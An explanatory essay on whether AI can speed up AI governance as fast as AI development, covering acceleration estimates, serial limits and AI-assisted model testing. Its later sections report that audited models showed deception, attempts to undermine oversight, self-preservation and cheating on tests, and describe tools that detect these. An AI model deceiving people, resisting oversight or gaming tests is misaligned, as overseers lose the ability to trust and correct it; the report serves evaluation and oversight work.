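# Whether AI assistance could speed up governance and verification as fast as AI development

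## The argument that AI could speed up governance too

AI governance means deciding what the makers and users of AI may do, and checking whether they comply. Governments do much of this work through laws, regulators and treaties. Standards bodies, independent testers and AI companies also do some of it. People have long worried that this work is slow, since a law can take years to pass and AI changes in the meantime. AI could widen the gap between governance and development, because AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones, but it could also narrow the gap, because officials can use AI to test models, draft rules and look for breaches. How well governance can keep pace probably varies by task, and depends partly on things unrelated to AI, such as how long a consultation must stay open or when a parliament sits.

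Law and oversight tend to change more slowly than the technology they govern, which researchers call the pacing problem. Nikhil Rathi (2026), head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms and markets in the UK, said in his June speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that "legislation will never keep up." He gave the example of Buy Now Pay Later, a form of short-term credit for shoppers, which took about six years to come under the FCA's authority. He added that the FCA had intervened before then, so oversight was delayed less than the law. He also said the FCA was exploring the use of AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where data sets run to a billion rows a day.

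Specialists in AI policy are mostly pessimistic as well. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that maps where experts disagree, conducted in mid-2024. In the first round, 81% of about 22 European respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, and 86% called this undesirable. The panel was small, with only two members from industry, and its answers are forecasts rather than measurements of an actual lag. One respondent rejected the premise, arguing that regulation sets out values that new technologies must fit, and that a technology-neutral law such as the EU's data protection regulation need not change whenever the technology does. That is partly right, but a durable law still needs people to apply it to each new system. The panel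 ranked enforcement resources first, ahead of technology-neutral definitions, when asked what would keep European AI rules useful over time.

### The governance cycle

Most acts of governance follow a similar series of steps, which together form the governance cycle. Someone notices a change in AI and tests it. Analysts work out what the results mean, and officials draft a response and consult the people it would affect. A minister, an agency or a legislature then decides. Inspectors monitor whether companies or states comply, and the authorities respond to what the inspectors find, which may start the cycle again. The cycle time is the calendar time that one pass takes, as distinct from the staff time it uses. A tool that saves an agency a hundred hours of reading does not shorten the cycle if the decision still comes on the same date.

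Four terms recur in this work. A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. A threshold is a measurable level above which legal duties apply. For example, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Verification is how parties to an agreement find out whether the others are complying. Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty, often after a vote in its legislature, and usually comes some time after signing.

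### The symmetry argument

The symmetry argument holds that if AI could shorten the governance cycle as much as it shortens AI research, governance would not have to fall further behind. The steps of the argument are roughly as follows.

1. **AI speeds up cognitive work**, such as reading, coding, analysis and writing. The testing of new models and the drafting of rules are the natural places to check this, because they most resemble the work that AI companies already hand to their own models.
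2. **Governance is largely cognitive work.** Public deliberation and the ratification of treaties put this premise under the most strain, since much of the time there goes on meeting, persuading and voting.
3. **Governments can use comparable AI.** The test is how long developers have their newest models to themselves, and whether inspectors who monitor compliance can use good models on sensitive material.
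4. **Therefore governance speeds up by a similar factor.** One can check this by setting cycle times beside measured rates of AI progress. Keeping legal thresholds up to date is a useful trial, because the job is narrow and recurs.

Each premise is plausible in a weak form, but the conclusion needs a stronger one. If half the time in a process goes on steps that AI cannot shorten, AI can at most double the speed of the whole process, however good it is. This limit also applies to AI research, which has slow steps such as training runs and experiments that need scarce computing power. For AI to speed up governance as much as AI research, the steps that AI cannot shorten must take up no larger a share of the time in governance than they do in AI research.

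Speeding up governance as much as AI development would only keep the existing gap between them from growing. Suppose a regulator now takes three generations of models to revise a rule. If both sides speed up tenfold, the revision arrives ten times sooner but is still three generations late. Anyone who thinks the gap is already too wide will want governance to speed up more than development.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, takes the hopeful view in *AI in regulatory design and delivery*. It sees uses for AI at most steps of the regulatory cycle, such as finding overlaps in existing law, drafting, sorting consultation responses and choosing which sites to inspect. It expects AI to allow more frequent review of rules, and thinks this "may be especially necessary" where the rules concern AI. It also reports that regulators are at an early stage, with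 few exploring or piloting the technology. One of its examples shows how uneven the gains may be. Germany's Federal Statistical Office is developing a system that finds the passages in draft laws likely to change businesses' compliance costs. AI will estimate the costs where they look low, and staff will estimate them by hand where they look high. That frees staff to work on the difficult laws, but these may take almost as long as before.

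The premise about comparable AI was already in doubt in 2025. Vaintrob (2025) wrote in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US federal government was falling behind the private sector in adopting AI, and warned that a growing gap would leave it unable to respond effectively to dangers that AI creates. A regulator can fall behind in this way even when anyone can buy access to the models, if its procurement and security rules stop officials from using them.

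### Earlier and later forms of the idea

The idea that AI must help regulate AI predates the current generation of models. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a proposal completed in 2019, Clark and Hadfield (2020) wrote that regulators would "almost certainly" need AI's help. Jack Clark was then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield divided her time between OpenAI and academic posts. They saw a shortage of money and talent as well as time. In 2017 Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion across all the sciences it funds.

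Their remedy was to bring private investment into regulation. A government would set the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators to achieve it. Every car company would have to hire one. A regulator might use machine learning on the cars' data to catch risky behaviour early. It would lose its licence if it missed the government's targets. The government could then oversee five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, includes benchmarks and red-teaming (organised attempts to make a system misbehave) among the regulators' tools.

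Clark and Hadfield saw two weaknesses in applying the scheme to the most advanced AI. Where only two or three companies build a kind of system, private regulators have too few customers to compete properly. A regulator paid by the companies it oversees also has a reason to go easy on them. Governments would therefore still need the expertise to judge private regulators' results and the will to revoke their licences. The scheme could speed up the invention of regulatory tools considerably, but governments would still have to do some of the slowest work.

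O'Keefe and Frazier make a more recent, related argument. They focus on automated compliance, in which AI systems do the work a company must do to obey a rule, but they pair it with automation on the regulator's side. An agency's AI could draft and analyse many more versions of a rule than its staff could. A company's AI could query the agency's AI about how a rule applies and get an answer almost at once. They concede that automation cannot shorten a duty with a fixed duration, such as a legal requirement that a developer wait six months before distributing a model. They also think that many governance tasks should stay exclusively human, which limits the speed-up even where the technology would permit more.

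### Forethought's case for building the tools early

The strongest positive case is Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for rapid AI progress, and its concern here is existential risk, the risk of events that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It groups the most promising tools into three clusters:

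- Epistemic tools help people see what is coming and judge what to believe. Examples are AI forecasters and automated fact-checkers.
- Coordination-enabling tools help groups reach agreements and keep them. An AI negotiator could search through more possible deals than human delegations have time for, and an AI arms inspector might examine secret sites without leaking what it saw.
- Risk-targeted tools address a particular danger. They include automated research on AI safety, better information security, and systems that screen for pandemic pathogens.

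Some of these would do more than speed up existing work. States sometimes refuse an agreement that all of them would prefer, because none can be sure that the others will comply. An inspector whom both sides trusted with secrets could make such an agreement possible. Forethought has since sketched specific products. *Design sketches* (2026) includes "ambient superforecasting", which would let an official type a question about the future and get a probability as good as a top human forecaster's. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* covers secure AI intermediaries, to which rival parties could give information that is now too sensitive to disclose in negotiations.

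Forethought argues for building these tools early, even if AI progress will make them possible anyway, because the order in which technologies arrive matters. Suppose an AI capability that makes a new weapon easy to design would arrive in March, and the tool for detecting such weapons in June. Bringing the tool forward by four months would be enough to put the defence in place first. When AI is improving quickly, models released a few months apart can also differ considerably in ability, so an agency that keeps up with the newest ones may have much better help than one that is slightly behind.

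The claimed gains are fairly modest. Forethought doubts that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades. Tools with obvious commercial value may arrive only weeks or months sooner, because companies will build them soon anyway, while neglected tools may arrive many months or even years sooner. Ways to speed up a tool include collecting data on how experts do a task, writing tests that reward good performance, building software around existing models, securing computing power, and fixing problems such as poor interfaces or users' lack of trust.

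The case is also politically attractive. Slowing a dangerous technology tends to need broad agreement, because if one developer stops, another can make the breakthrough instead. Speeding up a protective technology needs only someone willing to build it, as Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues. Few people object to better forecasting, but a campaign to slow AI puts its supporters in conflict with people who want AI products.

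The part of the argument about unilateral action applies mainly to building tools rather than to using them. One laboratory can write treaty-monitoring software on its own, but the software cannot verify anything until rival governments agree to give it access, and they will want to know who trained it. This obstacle is smaller for epistemic tools, which a single ministry can adopt for its own purposes.

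Forethought also warns that market investment may dwarf a public-spirited effort, or that a new generation of models may make the work obsolete. It adds that automating one field of research might speed up AI progress in general, which would reduce the time gained. It also cautions that coordination tools could help a small group seize power, and that tools for making binding commitments could make threats more credible.

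Forethought's argument doesn't depend on the conclusion of the symmetry argument. It requires only that some useful tools arrive earlier than they otherwise would, at moments when that matters. It could hold even if governance as a whole speeds up far less than AI research.

### Asymmetric acceleration

The main counter-argument comes from the same circle of researchers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do research could soon produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They grant that if every process in history sped up equally, as the symmetry argument requires, the same events would simply happen faster. But they argue that some things do not speed up, chiefly human thinking, learning and interaction, and that many institutions run on rigid schedules. When technology accelerates and these do not, which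 they call asymmetric acceleration, the effect is the same as slowing them down.

They illustrate it with a thought experiment in which all the technological change of 1925 to 2025 still happens over a hundred years, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of an ordinary waking day. People would have had a decade's worth of conscious time to absorb a century of inventions, and would presumably have made worse decisions about them. To reinforce the point, they imagine the Cuban missile crisis happening ten times as fast. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) considers a thirtyfold acceleration, in a world whose methods of governance "can barely keep up" already. By the same arithmetic, the waking day would shrink to about half an hour.

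The symmetry argument faces a difficulty if governance requires particular people, such as ministers, legislators or voters, to do some of the thinking themselves. Governance could then be hard to speed up even if it consisted entirely of cognitive work. An AI can write a briefing in a minute, but the minister still has to understand it.

The thought experiment, however, gives its sleepers no help during the other twenty-two hours. A minister with a hundred minutes a day would be much better placed if excellent advisers had done the reading and tested the options overnight than if she woke to a pile of unopened reports. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligent advisers might help significantly, but expect the speed of human brains and the pace of institutional schedules to remain bottlenecks. How much these slow a task depends on how much of it is preparation and how much is human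 judgement, and no thought experiment can settle that for both model testing and treaty ratification. People could also change the schedules, although that usually means going through the same slow procedures.

### Which problems can wait for better AI

A more radical hope than governance keeping pace with AI development is to postpone the hard problems of governance until AI is good enough to solve them. On this view, the only urgent task is to make superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) reliably do what humans intend, and everything else can wait for its help. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is right for some problems. They see limited value in searching for new drugs by hand today if AI will soon do it far better, and they would also leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later.

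Other problems may arrive before AI can help solve them. AI that can distort public debate may come before AI that can competently govern such systems. A group might also use moderately capable models to take over a country or a company. It would then control any better AI that came later, so others couldn't use that AI to restore the balance of power.

In other cases the problem comes late but the chance to deal with it comes early. States are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and those norms may affect how far countries build up drone armies later. Some agreements are also possible only while the outcome is uncertain. While neither the United States nor China knows which of them will lead, both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, and so might agree to share. Once one side has won, it has little reason to agree, and speeding up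 governance then would not bring the opportunity back.

Some delays may remain even with better AI. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence would not necessarily speed this up much. Officials need time to learn a subject before they can judge advice about it. Terms of office last for years, so the people in charge at the critical moment may have taken their posts well before it. These delays are the strongest reason to doubt that governance could speed up as much as AI development, but they are also the least certain part of the argument, because no government has yet negotiated with help from AI that capable.

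Officials may also lack access to AI that already exists. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States and the UK could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to revise such restrictions, arrange confidentiality terms with developers and train staff before the need becomes urgent. They also want AI tools for forecasting and policy advice to be widely used by then, which is close to Forethought's practical programme. But they dispute that the benefits will arrive on their own, or be large enough to let governments wait.

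They also consider slowing the technology down, so that institutions need to speed up less. Forethought raises the possibility of a worldwide agreement that technology and the economy should never grow more than five times faster than in 2023. States would need a credible way to check that others were complying, which *Project Ideas* describes as a big open problem.

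## How to compare the speed of governance with the speed of AI development

Governance keeps pace with AI development if its cycle time falls by at least the same factor as development speeds up. If AI companies start making two years' worth of progress in one, a rule that used to take 24 months must take 12. Cutting it to 18 months would be good by ordinary standards, but AI would still advance 50% further during the rulemaking than it did before.

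The test compares how much governance and AI development speed up, not how fast they are. If AI capabilities keep doubling every six months, a regulator with a fixed 24-month cycle will always act four doublings late. That lag may be far too long, but it grows only if the doubling time shortens and the cycle time doesn't. Each doubling is a bigger step than the one before, so someone who cares about what new models can do rather than the number of doublings might think that even a steady lag gets worse.

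A regulator therefore needs two figures about AI development. The current doubling time shows how late the regulator's rules are, and the factor by which development has accelerated shows how much faster the regulator must become. Researchers know the doubling time much better than the acceleration.

### Measurements of AI development

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures it. METR has about a hundred tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it pays professionals to attempt most of them and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance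 of success to the time a person needed, and finds the point where the chance is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. They report that the best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, but warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

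The size of the acceleration depends on which earlier doubling time is used. METR's original data showed a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to a January note by METR (2026) on its revised set of tasks. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 1.9 times as fast. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the earlier doubling time as four months, which reduces the speedup to 1.1 times. METR also changed its tasks between the two measurements, and according to its January note, the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are included.

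The time horizons of individual models are very uncertain. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

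METR has also directly estimated the acceleration at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks studying the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

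The main public evidence that AI development has accelerated is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it. Outsiders cannot fully check these judgements because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

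The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone would fit a one-time jump followed by progress at the old rate. A regulator who tracked only released models might have missed the acceleration.

AI development can speed up for reasons other than AI's own contribution to it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found acceleration in three of four measures of capability and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The cause doesn't matter for the test, because a regulator has to keep up with the pace whatever produced it.

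OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers a different kind of measurement, based on the tasks its researchers handed to AI agents in their actual work. Agents are models that carry out a series of steps on their own. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents, working unaided, finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that results varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models.

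Doubling the share of tasks that agents complete would not necessarily double the speed of research, because the tasks they complete may not be the ones that were holding it up. OpenAI's figures do suggest how well METR's time horizons apply to ordinary work. If agents succeed at just under half of the tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon on that work is probably not much more than a few hours, far short of METR's 27 hours.

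In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. If these data are representative, useful capability doubles more slowly than every 3.6 months, and rules arrive fewer doublings late than METR's rate would suggest. Naam considers objections, including that some of the tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google.

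The main evidence against acceleration comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on a new model, which finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code by then, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

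In late November, by contrast, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster launches (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks, but these versions trade speed against depth in different ways, so the number of releases is a poor guide to how much capability has improved. The interview and the October report are compatible if AI has sped up parts of the work but not yet the whole, or if the whole has sped up since October. The October report deserves more weight for now because it rests on a measured trend.

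A regulator could therefore reasonably plan for a factor of 2, but that figure comes from one company. The acceleration across the industry could be much smaller.

### The serial limit

A short formula shows how far the steps that AI cannot shorten hold back the rest. Let the whole process take one unit of time, and let *p* be the share of that time that AI can shorten and *s* the factor by which AI shortens it. The part that AI can shorten now takes *p*/*s*. The remainder, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before. The overall speed-up *S* is the old time divided by the new time:

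S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and *S* approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − *p*), called the serial limit. Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

An illustrative rule takes 24 months to make. Analysis and drafting take 10 months, which AI can shorten. The other 14 months, for consultation, approvals, the decision itself and fixed waiting periods, stay the same. The share of the time that AI can shorten, *p*, is therefore 10/24, or about 0.42. If AI makes analysis and drafting ten times faster, they take one month and the rule takes 15, so the overall speedup, *S*, is 1.6. If AI makes them instantaneous, the rule takes 14 months and *S* is 1.71, so speeding up these steps more than tenfold saves at most one more month. Neither case reaches the factor of 2 needed to match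 a doubled pace of AI development, which would mean finishing in 12 months.

The test's result depends heavily on how much development has accelerated. The table shows the result for the same rule across the range of estimates above, from Google's finding of no significant acceleration to the top of METR's plausible range.

| Acceleration of AI development | Cycle time needed to keep pace | Speed-up needed in the 10 months of analysis and drafting |
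|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | None |
| 1.3 times | 18.5 months | 2.2 times |
| 1.4 times | 17.1 months | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 12.6 months | Out of reach |
| 3 times | 8 months | Out of reach |

Fairly ordinary AI tools would be enough for this rule below a threshold of 1.71, but above it no AI would be good enough unless the other 14 months were also shortened.

One can also express the lag in capability doublings. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a rule that takes 24 months lags by about 6.7 doublings, or roughly hundredfold growth in the time horizon. A rule that takes 15 months lags by about 4.2 doublings, or roughly eighteenfold growth. That is a large improvement, and worth having even though it fails the test. But suppose development has just doubled its pace, cutting the doubling time from 7.2 months to 3.6. At the earlier pace, the 24-month process, with no help from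 AI, lagged by only 3.3 doublings, so the regulator is now further behind despite cutting nine months from its process.

The split between 10 and 14 months is invented, and an agency would need to replace it with figures from its own records. Calculating *p* requires the length of each stage, not just the total. For example, knowing that Buy Now Pay Later took six years to come under the FCA's authority is not enough to calculate *p*.

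METR's own testing is a real example on a much smaller scale. To measure a model's time horizon, METR launches about 1,000 runs, which should in theory take about a day. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because staff have to set up access to the model and adjust the software around it, equipment breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people check the runs in which the model may have cheated. In a two-week evaluation, making the runs instantaneous would raise the overall speed by only about 8%. AI might also shorten some of the other work, so *p* depends on what people are prepared to let it do.

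A two-week evaluation takes only about an eighth of a doubling at the current rate of AI development. If development became twice as fast and the evaluation did not speed up at all, it would still take only about a quarter of a doubling. Keeping pace matters much more for a process that takes years.

### The same limit in AI research

A fair comparison has to count delays in AI development as well as in governance, because training runs and scarce computing power hold up AI research too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up research most where reasoning or simulation is enough, and least where experiments are slow or expensive.

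Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how large the effect of that waiting is. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. Her argument goes backwards from the doubled pace to the help that researchers must be getting:

1. Progress in capability comes from more training computation and from better algorithms. Only the algorithms improve faster when researchers do. For progress as a whole to double, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
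2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, in a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Researchers must then be working about four to nine times as fast.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Sustaining the faster pace takes still more help, so the present figure may be about ten.

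Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. On this account, a tenfold speed-up in research labour only doubles the speed of progress.

Putting those two numbers into the serial formula, with *S* at 2 and *s* at 10, gives a *p* of about 0.56. AI research at Anthropic then behaves like a process in which AI can shorten 56% of the time, compared with 42% for the illustrative rule. To match the company, a regulator with equally good tools would have to apply them to 13.3 of its 24 months instead of 10. This difference is smaller than the usual contrast between fast laboratories and slow ministries suggests, which is a point in favour of the symmetry argument.

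The comparison may get worse for governance as AI improves. If the serial formula were exactly right for AI research, progress could never go more than about 2.25 times as fast as before, however good the AI. The Cobb-Douglas model has no such ceiling, because it lets labour partly replace computation. Researchers with more time to think can choose better experiments and waste fewer of them. In this model, a hundredfold speed-up in labour would let them discover better algorithms ten times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Governance includes steps that extra labour cannot shorten, such as a 90-day consultation period.

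Researchers disagree about which model fits better. Thomas Kwa, for example, disagrees with some colleagues at METR about how to model such gains. In a discussion of one of his posts, a commenter considers the case where everything except coding is a strict bottleneck. If those other activities took half the time beforehand, faster coding could at most double output, which is the serial limit with *p* at one half. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. If METR is right, a process that roughly keeps up now could fall well behind later without slowing down.

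### Parallel work, extra checking and dropped steps

The serial formula assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. In practice, steps often overlap. If analysts work while a consultation is open anyway, speeding up their work doesn't make the process finish sooner, so *p* should include only the time when everyone else is waiting for them.

Doing steps at the same time can also help. Suppose that 3 of the 14 fixed months in the example are a legal review that officials could carry out during the consultation. With tenfold AI help, the rule would then take 12 months instead of 15, which is just enough to match a doubled pace. This would save three times as much time as replacing the tenfold AI with one that did its work instantly.

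Running many AI agents at once is another kind of parallel work, and figures about it are easy to misread. OpenAI's research organisation was running the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for each human workday, but Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures how long the agents run, not what they achieve. When METR designs tasks, it similarly treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many workers could share them. Reading ten thousand replies to a consultation can be divided in much the same way. Working out what the replies mean for the rule as a whole is harder to divide, so extra agents will shorten it much less.

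Parallel agents also make time savings hard to measure. METR (2026) reported in February that it could not reliably time software developers who used several agents at once. An agency that measures its progress in staff hours might have the same problem. The start and end dates of a process are a safer guide.

Extra checking works against the gains. If people must spend time verifying what AI produces, that time goes into the denominator as a further term *c*, the added checking as a share of the original cycle:

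S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s + c)

Two months of extra checks would increase the time needed to make the rule from 15 months to 17 and reduce *S* from 1.6 to 1.4. Nine months of extra checks would cancel the gain. So human review could become the main constraint even if AI drafts very well.

METR measured a loss of this kind in a trial in early 2025, when developers took 19% longer over tasks if they used AI tools, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Those tools are now old, and by early 2026 METR thought developers were probably working faster with AI than a year earlier. But it considered its new data very weak evidence of how much faster, partly because lower pay may have changed which developers took part.

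An agency could also save time by leaving steps out, so a useful comparison has to hold the quality of the work roughly constant. If the agency skipped a three-month consultation, the 15-month rule would take 12 months and *S* would be 2. But the process and its result would be different, and the improvement over 15 months would have little to do with AI.

Comparing the speed of governance with the speed of AI development is hard because AI changes what people choose to do. In a survey from May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, meaning how long tasks take, and value, meaning what a respondent's team or managers would find worthwhile. Gains in speed can exceed gains in value when people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that were not worth doing before. A regulator might likewise produce six drafts of a rule when one would have been enough, and report a large rise in output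 even though the rule took effect no sooner.

Measuring the speed of AI development requires the same care. A company that cuts its safety testing from six weeks to two will release its next model a month earlier, even if its researchers work no faster. Regulators still have to deal with the earlier release, but they should not count that month when estimating how much AI speeds up research.

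## Testing new models with AI help

Testing a new model should be one of the easier parts of governance to speed up, because much of the work is software engineering and reading. An evaluation usually has eight steps: testers get access to the model, choose a risk, build tasks, draw out the model's best performance, run the tests, read the transcripts, judge the result and report it. AI now does much of the work in the middle steps but much less at the start and end, and it cannot replace people in tests that measure people as well as the model.

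### Access and the choice of risk

Testers need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and then they have to do some engineering. METR has to set up access controls and to debug interfaces its staff have not used before. For an open model, it has to find a host that runs the model correctly and keeps no data, because its tasks are private. AI can help with the debugging but not with the permission. Testers may also need facts only the developer has. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

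People still choose which risks to examine, but AI can point them to possible problems. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for this. A researcher writes a short instruction, and a model called the auditor turns it into a conversation with the model under test, playing the user and simulating any software tools. Another model, the judge, then scores the transcript for misbehaviour. Anthropic ran 111 instructions on 14 leading models and found deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight.

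Petri automates a large part of red-teaming. Anthropic says a researcher can use it to test a hunch about a model with "only minutes of hands-on effort". That excludes the time the conversations take to run, but it still makes it practical to test more hunches, since a researcher would otherwise have to build an environment for each one.

Governments can use Petri too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried an early version on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic handed Petri over to the non-profit Meridian Labs, it reported that the institute had made the tool a major part of its testing for whether models would sabotage AI research. For this kind of test, the symmetry argument's premise about comparable AI is well supported.

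### Writing the tasks

Once researchers know which behaviour they want to measure, AI can write the tests. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a second open-source tool from Anthropic. One model reads a description of the behaviour and decides what counts as an example. It then invents scenarios that might provoke the behaviour and plays them out with the model being tested. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and another model writes a report on all of them. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

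Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to build tests of four behaviours, including self-preservation and encouraging users' delusions, and ran them on 16 models. They say the tests took "a few days" to devise, refine and generate. Each model went through three sets of 100 scenarios per behaviour, producing 19,200 transcripts. At five minutes each, a person would need 1,600 hours to read them. By comparison, an earlier sabotage test that researchers built by hand has 17 environments.

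During those few days, people had to specify the behaviour precisely, generate small samples, and adjust the instructions until the scenarios captured what they meant. Bloom's judge can usually recognise flattery or bias by reading, but it may be unable to tell whether a difficult proof is correct or a program works. Because Bloom simulates its tools, it also cannot capture behaviour that depends on real consequences.

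AI is weaker at deciding what is worth testing. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless a design can meet METR's bar without being good enough to use. Together with Bloom, they suggest that most of the time AI saves comes after a person has decided what to measure. This may change, given how much the models improved in a year.

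### Elicitation and test runs

A model can fail a task because of a poor setup rather than a lack of ability, so testers first try to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation. METR does this on a small set of practice tasks. Its staff choose a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its work) and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model on a separate, larger set of tasks.

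Much of this is ordinary engineering, so AI could probably take on more of it. But if an AI does the eliciting, the result depends on how well it elicits. Gupta and colleagues told a model to become more and more cheerful as a conversation went on, and had several other models try to bring this out. The altered model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary one on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 did the eliciting, compared with about six points higher when the others did. A tester who had used only GPT-5 might have missed the trait. Poor elicitation is particularly dangerous in a safety test because it makes the model look safer than it is.

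### Reading the transcripts

Testers used to rely mainly on pass rates, the share of attempts in which a model succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that pass rates alone can hide important details. Those details are in the transcripts, which record what the model wrote, which tools it used and what happened. Each transcript can run to dozens of pages.

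In one case study, the UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts. At two dozen pages each, that would be more than 150,000 pages. It found that models failed some tasks because they lacked the ability, and others because they refused or their tools were faulty. One model refused about 30% of its tasks. If such a model passed 35% of all its tasks, it would have passed half of those it tried, so its overall pass rate would badly understate its ability.

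AI models also check test transcripts for cheating by the model being tested. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a system that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation built because staff could not feasibly read every transcript. Three models receive the transcript, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that test. Each reports any cheating it finds, with a justification, the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. The centre counts a case if the average confidence is at least 5.

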